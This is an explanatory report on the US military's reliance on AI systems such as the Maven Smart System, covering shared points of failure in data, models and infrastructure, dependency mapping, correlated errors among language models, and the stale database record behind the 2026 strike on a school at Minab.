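# Military Dependence on AI: Shared Points of Failure in Data, Models and Infrastructure, and How to Reduce Them

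## What military AI systems do and what they rely on

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in images, forecast what units will need, summarise documents and recommend actions. Much of it consists of decision-support systems, which sort information and recommend options while a person formally decides. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own, are a separate class. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers these weapons but not decision-support systems.

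Many of these systems share databases, models, networks and suppliers, so a single fault can affect several military functions at once. Most of the public evidence is American. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) publishes testimony and strategy papers about its AI, and much less is public about Israel, Ukraine, the NATO allies and China.

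### Intelligence, logistics and command

US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained intelligence analysts could watch, and nobody ever reviewed some of it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery. Developers train image-recognition software, or computer vision, on example images, and it then marks likely vehicles or people in new footage so that analysts know where to look. Data fusion software puts radar returns, intercepted signals, images and written reports about the same place onto one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, has said that analysts without such tools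 spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Logistics staffs use AI mainly to forecast. The US Air Force's PANDA tool turns logistics data into maintenance alerts (Hardin, *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*). It uses aircraft sensor readings and maintenance history to predict which components are likely to fail. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's programme overview, *PANDA*, the tool saves thousands of maintenance hours a year. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US forces with fuel, medical goods and spare parts, had more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use by March 2025, including some that forecast demand (Reece, 2025, *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support*). Adoption is less advanced in logistics than in targeting. An Air Force general told reporters in July 2026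 that the service had started using AI in maintenance and supply but needed to "jump in a little deeper" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The software proposes targets to commanders and ways to attack them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which an analyst asks for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite pictures of hidden vehicles and civilians' social-media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. The analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the analyst asks again, this time only for aircraft already on station, and the revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby.

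Systems of this kind are also in use outside the United States. Tech Brew reports that Israel used several in Gaza, and that a former Israeli chief of staff said one of them could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. It also describes AI that helps drones navigate in Ukraine.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress that analysts at the time spent sixteen-hour days watching such video (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over the work and built the present platform. Below, "Maven" means the software that people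 log in to, and "Project Maven" means the wider programme.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to CSIS and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All US combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run American operations) use it, as do NATO allies. In October the Marine Corps opened it to every unit, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget, and moved it under Stanley's office, which became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*). Stanley says that Maven has already replaced "six, eight,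 ten" older systems. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes plans to add force readiness, supply chains and budget data.

Maven's older layers are computer-vision models, each trained for a narrow task, and software that combines data feeds. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, that software drew on 179 sources in 2024. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. They let users ask questions in ordinary language, search uploaded documents, get draft summaries and courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of the vision models' detections. The first language model on Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon replaced after a contract dispute. A senior official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by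 October* (Vincent, 2026) said that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

Accounts differ on how much the language model matters. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* treats it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps the other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets. The article's main argument is that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write instead that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Maven's history shows that it can run without a language model, but its users might not keep up their pace without one, since usage figures from the Iran war suggest they rely on it a good deal.

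### From sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a warehouse. The video travels over a military network into a data store that Maven can read. A vision model scans the frames, finds a shape that resembles the launchers in its training data, and attaches a label and a position. Maven places this detection alongside its other data on the location, such as intercepted signals and the Defense Intelligence Agency's records of known sites.

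The launcher appears inside a yellow box on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, the user can view nearby aircraft and other weapons and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm ranks the options.

Defense One describes the older human procedure that surrounds the software. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the units that will fly. Pentagon policy still requires that a human select every target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that new imagery comes back through the same feeds after the strike, and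 that Maven can use the damage assessments to produce a new target list within minutes.

### The scale of use in the Iran war

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. They had struck more than 2,000 after 96 hours and about 13,000 after 38 days. The first day's total was about three times the campaign's daily average of some 340. A partial White House breakdown, cited by Klare, lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

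The staffs also relied on language models. Pentagon use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) in a day, according to a spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text daily.

Nearly all of these numbers come from the Pentagon, the White House or people close to the programme. They count targets struck, but don't separate Maven's contribution from that of the available aircraft and munitions, or show how many of the targets were correct or worth hitting. Claims about future speed need even more caution. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models multiply targeting speed by five, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Manson's book is also the source of Kane and Chaudhry's figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, which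 is five times the highest published daily figure for Iran.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. An exercise has no enemy jamming communications links or moving decoys, so the comparison probably overstates how much Maven reduces the need for staff, but even a much smaller reduction would change how a headquarters is staffed.

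### GenAI.mil, the January strategy and Agent Network

Maven serves operations and intelligence. For everyday work, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a portal that offers commercial chatbots to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. By May 2026 the portal had 1.2 million users, who had set up more than 60,000 software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Fewer than half of Pentagon staff were using AI in June, and it was still unclear whether their output was any good, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

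The Department of War (2026) issued the AI strategy behind all this in January. In it, the defense secretary orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and starts seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. A new board may waive any testing, contracting or security requirement that is not in statute, and new commercial models are to reach users within 30 days of release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which discourages rehearsing without it. The secretary writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." One provision works against dependence by requiring programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help.

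Agent Network, another of the seven projects, followed in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents do not select or strike targets themselves. It promises rigorous testing but gives no results. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as embedding the agents in command systems such as Maven. The project builds on Palantir's existing software, so it adds another function to a platform that already supports many. The strategy had called for first demonstrations of all seven projects within six months, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline.

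### Data, models and infrastructure

Every system described so far depends on data, models and infrastructure. These fail in different ways, and each failure looks different to the operator.

Data validity means that the data a system uses are true, current, complete and fit for the decision. When it fails, the user gets a plausible but wrong answer. According to the preliminary assessment that Klare cites, US intelligence maps still listed a building at Minab in Iran as part of a military base years after it became a school. If a database contains such an error, the software still works as designed, and the analyst sees an ordinary target entry with accurate coordinates.

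Model robustness is how well an AI model keeps its performance when conditions differ from those it was trained and tested in, or when someone tries to fool it. A model that isn't robust usually fails by giving worse answers. An analysis from the Defense Logistics Agency warns that the agency's planning models rely solely on historical demand and may not suit a modern battlefield. If a war uses up spare parts in proportions not seen in peacetime, the forecast will still arrive on schedule but will be less accurate, and a supply officer may notice only after weeks of shortages.

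Infrastructure resilience is the ability of networks, data centres, power and satellites to keep working, or recover quickly, after damage or attack. Without it, users get no answer from an AI system when this infrastructure is hit. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. A headquarters that runs its software in only one data centre will be unable to load its maps if a strike disables that centre.

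A failure is obvious when the screen goes blank, but harder to notice when a network fault leaves out-of-date data on display. For example, if the link to a single sensor drops while the map stays up, the operator may treat an hour-old position as live.

### The case for adoption

Pentagon officials accept that AI makes errors but argue that the alternative is worse. "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action," Stanley said in September 2026, and the record supports this view. Under the old methods, video went unwatched and tired people moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems, risking a mistake with each transfer. Stanley argues that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, but should make fewer as a team in which each checks the other. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, says that AI also lets leaders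 decide faster than the enemy can react. Rivals are investing too. Stanley cites expert estimates that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion into the energy and computing that AI needs.

The argument about mutual checking depends on people having time to check. Tech Brew suggests that about 20 people now do the target identification that once took 2,000. If 20 people did this work on the first day in Iran, each for a twelve-hour shift, one person could spend an average of about 14 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets. The true figure could be much higher, since staffs vet many targets before a war starts and the number of people involved is not public. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the system has already framed the choice by the time a human sees it, because it selects and ranks the targets. More time would not fully solve that problem.

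Stanley also compares the old methods with AI that is working. People planning for failure need to know what happens when the AI stops and the old methods are no longer available. Maven has replaced up to ten earlier systems, and a targeting cell of 20 people cannot do the work of 2,000 by hand.

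## Map the dependencies and find the shared points of failure

Before a headquarters can judge whether it could fight without Maven, it has to know which of its jobs depend on Maven and what Maven depends on. A dependency map records this by listing what a mission needs, down to the databases, buildings and companies. Planners can then find the shared points of failure, which are single databases, models, networks, buildings or suppliers whose failure stops or corrupts several functions at once.

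### The procedure

The Pentagon's published method for mission-based cyber risk assessment comes close to this kind of mapping. It ranks cyber risks by the harm they would do to a military mission. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) applies the method to an invented emergency-response system with a cloud-based hub, a gateway in each vehicle and a terminal for users. The system's three missions are communications, managing the vehicle fleet and managing the response.

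Analysts first mark the critical data, which here are the vehicles' condition and position and the software updates. They then score every way into the system from 1 to 5 on how feasible an attack is and, separately, on how skilled the likely attacker is. The terminal's USB ports score 1 for feasibility because the owners have switched them off and filled them with epoxy. The companies that supply the gateway and the terminal score 5 on both. In one finding, an attacker cuts the navigation feed from the gateway to the terminal so that users can no longer see where the vehicles are, which the analysts rate as a high-impact failure of the fleet mission.

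This method deals with cyberattacks on a single system. The same reasoning works for fires, power cuts, wrong data and cancelled contracts, and across many systems:

1. Choose one mission and write down what counts as success, with a time limit.
2. List the functions the mission needs, including those that people still carry out by phone or on paper.
3. Trace each function to its data, its model, the network and computers it runs on, their power, and the supplier of each. Then ask who supplies the supplier.
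4. Mark every item that appears more than once.
5. For each marked item, ask what else stops if it fails, in this mission and in others. Ask also how long the mission can wait and what people would use instead.

Engineers can't map the dependencies alone. Standard's working group also includes operators, maintainers, logisticians and intelligence specialists. Operators often know of a spreadsheet or a phone call that a process depends on but that isn't in any design document.

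### A fictional resupply mission

Suppose three air-defence batteries protect a port. The mission is to deliver interceptor missiles from a depot within 12 hours of a battery's request. Each battery asks for more when it has about 36 hours' worth left, so the staff can lose 24 hours before a launcher runs empty. A first map might look like this:

| Function | Data | Model | Network and computers | Power | Supplier |
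|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count missiles at the batteries | Battery stock reports | None | Satellite link, data centre A | Generators, city grid | Company P |
| Forecast use over three days | Battery stock reports, history of raids | Demand forecast | Data centre A | City grid | Company P |
| Find missiles at the depot | Depot ledger | None | Fibre cable, data centre A | City grid | Company P |
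| Plan trucks and route | Depot ledger, road map | Route planner | Data centre A | City grid | Company Q, on P's platform |
| Warn the convoy of air threats | Radar tracks | Threat classifier | Satellite link, data centre B | City grid | Company R |
| Draft and approve the order | Battery stock reports, forecast | Language model | Data centre A | City grid | Company P, with a model from Company S |

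The city grid appears in all six rows, so data centre B is less separate from data centre A than it looks. Data centre A and Company P each appear in five rows, the battery stock reports in three, and the satellite link and the depot ledger in two.

If data centre A burns down, five functions stop. The staff can phone the batteries and the depot and plan a route on a paper map, and with 24 hours available they would probably manage. But if data centre A also runs the port's aircraft maintenance alerts and medical evacuation schedule, the same few clerks would have to replace all three services by phone on the same night. People who back up several functions are also a shared point of failure, and planners should include them on the dependency map.

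A wrong stock report does its damage while every screen keeps working. If a battery reports 20 missiles when it has 8, the count shows 20, the forecast shows no shortage, and the language model drafts no order. These results match only because they all come from the same record, so the match doesn't confirm that the record is correct. Someone at the battery has to count the missiles to check it.

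The table also omits a shared dependency, because the form had no column for logins. All six functions, including the convoy warning that runs in data centre B, check users' passwords against one login server in data centre A. Losing data centre A would therefore stop all six functions, and the convoy would drive without warning of air attack.

### One platform or several

Palantir is acquiring a position similar to Company P's in this example. According to Defense One, Maven has already replaced up to ten older systems, and Stanley describes the goal as a "golden thread" of data running from the sensors to the decision and the action that follows. The Iran war also showed that there was no good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. Stanley now wants to connect supply data back to procurement to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days, but admits this is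 something "we're not good at" (Harper).

The US Army is also replacing nine separate ammunition systems with software from a Palantir subsidiary, under a $48.1 million award (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). The subsidiary has 12 months to build the software and will then support it for five years.

Allies are buying the same platform. NATO acquired a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations in March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025) and has since started building it into its largest exercises (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had signed a contract for Maven. Two weeks earlier, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives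 as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) had described European defence ministries looking for ways to rely less on Palantir.

The best argument for one platform is that the separate systems it replaces don't share information well. The Army's ammunition systems operate independently, so when a unit changes its training schedule, the change may not reach the people who plan its ammunition. Lower-level forecasts are often based on assumptions and past trends. Disconnected databases cause similar problems in targeting. With one platform, staff correct an error in one place, stop copying figures by hand and learn a single tool.

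*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), an opinion piece, argues against concentration. Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The piece argues that renting software limits the military's ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions, and that in some cases the military has become too reliant on one vendor to switch to a better product. Its main concern is democratic control, but the same facts matter for continuity.

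If a task needs nine separate systems, each working 99 per cent of the time and failing independently, it will be unavailable 8.6 per cent of the time, or about 32 days a year. Replacing the nine with one platform that also works 99 per cent of the time cuts this to less than 4 days. However, a failure of that platform stops all work at once, whereas if one of the nine systems fails, work that needs only the other eight can continue. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the outage figures for Maven that an outsider would need to make this comparison with real numbers.

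Separate installations of one platform give partial protection. If NATO's version runs on its own computers, the loss of an American data centre would not stop it. But a faulty update or an undiscovered flaw in code that both versions share could still disable both.

One platform seems the better choice for daily work wherever gaps between databases cause mistakes, provided that the few functions a mission can't wait for also work outside it. In the resupply example, the depot and each battery could keep a daily copy of the stock figures on a laptop with its own login. The Army asked bidders for its ammunition software to support users with poor connections or none. Keeping an old system running as the backup is more expensive than keeping copies, because someone has to maintain it and staff have to practise on it. The old system may also run on the same network as the new one.

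### What a second copy is worth

Suppose a function needs a database, a model, a network, power and a login service, and stops if any one of them fails. If each of the five works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once 0.99⁵ = 95.1 per cent of the time. The function is therefore down 4.9 per cent of the time, or about 18 days a year, even though every supplier has delivered the 99 per cent it promised.

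If the chain has a complete second copy that fails independently of the first, both are down at once 0.049 × 0.049 = 0.24 per cent of the time, or about 21 hours a year. This is the usual argument for backups, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the copies fail independently.

Two copies can also fail from one cause, such as a flood, a bad software update or an expired certificate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry developed in the 1970s for its backup safety equipment, is the simplest way to include it. Let q be the fraction of time that one copy is down, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures whose cause also disables the other copy. Then:

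both down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With q at 4.9 per cent, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both copies down | Time lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 21 hours |
| One tenth | 0.68% | 2.5 days |
| Half | 2.5% | 9 days |
| All | 4.9% | 18 days |

Even when only a tenth of failures have a common cause, those failures account for about 70 per cent of the time that both copies are down. Adding a third copy would cut the time with no working copy from 2.5 days to 1.8. Keeping two copies and halving the number of common-cause failures would cut it to 1.7 days, probably for less money.

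The login server from the resupply mission is an example of this. If the two chains have separate databases, models, networks and power but share one login service, the function is down about 4 days a year, nearly five times as long as with two fully separate copies.

The model assumes that the two copies are alike, that either can carry the whole load, and that every failure either stays within one copy or disables both at once. It also assumes that repairs take equally long in both cases and that the switch from one copy to the other always works. The value of β should come from records of past failures, but armed forces don't publish such records for their AI systems. The model fits war even less well, because an enemy looks for the shared parts and attacks them when losing them would do the most harm. The calculation counts only outages, so it treats a system that keeps running on false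 data as available. Planners can use it to compare two designs, but not to forecast downtime in a war.

### Why a second AI model may not be an independent copy

A planner might try to catch one AI model's mistakes by putting the same question to another company's model. Software engineers took a similar approach long before language models with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The method is as reliable as intended only if the programs fail on different inputs.

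In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of a small anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

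Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results once the computer rounds the numbers.

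Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed their work. The experiment does have limits, since the programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

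*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was in the geometry. The specification requires the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using models from different companies or different programming languages didn't eliminate the shared failures.

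Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The improvement is less general than it looks, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and two sound programs will always outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because two of their programs shared a fault.

Language models that answer questions directly have the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they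 came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer in more than 99 per cent of the cases where both erred, although the two companies have no publicly known link.

Those percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. A planner also needs to know how often every model is wrong at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 questions, and independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli then converted the overlap into a number of independent votes:

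effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. The formula makes nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and two models to about 1.4. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for nine equally accurate independent voters. The "correct" answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

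Planners who compare models two at a time can still underestimate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent expected from the correlations between pairs. Some problems make every model fail for the same reason, and averages over pairs do not capture this. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be between 3 and 8 per cent. Chen's work suggests that planners can check for shared failures directly by giving all the candidate models the same questions with known answers and counting those that every model gets wrong, because no vote or selection among the models' answers can correct them.

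A majority vote among models can be wrong even when one of them has the right answer. At least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4 per cent of questions about Colombian law, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)).

None of these experiments used military images or supply records, so their numbers won't carry over directly to a targeting cell or a depot. But their results point in the same direction, and Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models gives little reason to expect that better models will solve the problem. A second supplier's model is still valuable when the first supplier's service goes down, but it is a weaker check on whether an answer is true than different evidence, such as a physical count or another type of sensor.

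### Tight coupling and cascades

A map of shared parts can still miss failures that spread from one part to the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy substitute. Small faults can then combine faster than people can understand them.

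In the resupply mission, a clerk who phones the depot before sending an order provides slack, because the clerk may notice that a battery has asked for missiles it can't store. If the software sends the order itself, trucks could be on the road within minutes. The depot ledger then shows fewer missiles, and the planning software puts off another battery's delivery because the stock looks too low. The false count has started a cascade, in which each failure causes the next. Small Wars Journal's *The AI Battlespace* (2026) describes a similar cascade, in which one corrupted AI recommendation spreads through software updates and automated settings, but gives no real military example.

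Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure coupling or complexity. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found that crews can run tightly coupled operations with few accidents if they train constantly and have spare people. Both views support marking on the map every link where data pass from one system to the next without a person or a pause in between. Planners should then decide where a delay is worth the loss of speed.

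### Signs of a bad map

A dependency map is incomplete if it lists only the company named on the contract. Besides Palantir and Anthropic, Toh and Mullins name Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition company Clarifai in their account of Project Maven. They wrote in October 2026 that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Anthropic's model from critical systems, a dependency that a map listing only Palantir would not have shown.

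The staff should examine each backup as closely as the main system and record its login service, power, network and source of software updates. The update source is easy to overlook. In Standard's invented emergency system, updates for the vehicle equipment come through the cloud hub. A spare gateway updated from the same hub could receive the same malicious code as the one it replaces.

An old map is another warning sign. Maven has grown so fast in 2026 that a map from January would already be badly out of date. Standard guidance recommends repeating the risk assessment throughout a system's life, and a new model, data feed or contract is a sensible reason to do so. Every entry in the map should carry a date and the name of the person who confirmed it.

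A drill can test the map. The staff list the functions they expect to lose when they disconnect one item, then disconnect it in a training copy of the system and compare the result with their list. In the resupply example, they would expect to lose five functions when they disconnected data centre A. The convoy warning would also fail, and when they looked for the reason, they would find the login server.

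## Check that the data are current and correct

To find a wrong record, somebody has to compare it with the place it describes. Disconnecting servers in a drill won't reveal the error, because the software runs normally on wrong data. The best-documented case in which nobody made this comparison in time is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although most of the public information about its causes comes from unnamed officials.

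### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that three missiles hit the compound. Other accounts say there were two missiles.

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound. A satellite image from 2013 shows a single site, while one from 2016 shows a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation based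 on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review (summarised in Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026).

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which US forces develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. One reason may be that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy (The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). Central Command then took its coordinates for the strike from the agency's outdated data.

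The software that planners used to develop targets contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*).

Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

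### What officials have confirmed

Officials have confirmed little on the record beyond the existence of an investigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that "we're still investigating" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Admiral Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "mistakes are made", and in July doubted that a conclusive report was possible. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame.

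Even the finding that the United States was responsible comes from leaks. Reuters first reported it on 5 March, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), and six days later the New York Times reported that the target data were outdated. Several news organisations have since confirmed the outdated data through their own sources, though some of these sources may be the same people. The claim that warnings were bypassed is less certain because it relies on CNN's sources alone.

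An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026)). The Pentagon had not published it by early December.

Accounts differ on the number of dead. In March Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, at least 175. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, while Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The most detailed count is the Minab prosecutor's final figure of 156, which comprises 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Crust News, a small partisan outlet, reported it in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School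 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The prosecutor's figure is more believable than the higher ones because an Iranian official had no obvious motive to lower the toll.

Some investigators reject the view that the strike was a mistake. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls’ school targeting likely ‘deliberate’* (2026) did so within days. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The later reporting on the stale record makes it less likely that planners knew they were aiming at a school, but it doesn't settle the legal question. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that gross failures to verify a target can themselves be evidence of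 recklessness.

### An old database and its late replacement

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its content by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency is building a more automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. MARS still wasn't ready when US forces went to war with Iran six years later.

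The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old, so outdated data were a problem before Maven. When Bloomberg asked the agency about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly but referred to its analysts' thorough work.

A newer platform doesn't automatically correct old records. Maven reportedly inherited the school's incorrect classification (Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*), and MARS could have the same problem. If engineers copy old records into MARS without reviewing them, they will also copy the incorrect ones, perhaps with new dates.

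### Five checks, in order

A headquarters can't wait for MARS, but it can check the records it plans to use. Armed forces don't publish how long these checks take, so the times below are rough estimates.

The analyst first checks the record's provenance, meaning who created it, from which image or report, and who has changed it since. This takes seconds if the database stores the provenance, and perhaps an hour if someone has to search old files. The check catches rumours, copying mistakes and entries with no evidence behind them, but it misses records that used to be true. The Minab entry might well have passed, because the building had been part of a military compound.

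The second check is the date of the last review. This is the easiest of the five checks because a computer can sort a whole database by date in minutes. Each record needs two dates, one for when someone last looked at it and one for when the newest evidence behind it was collected. Otherwise, a clerk who corrects a spelling could make a 2013 description look new.

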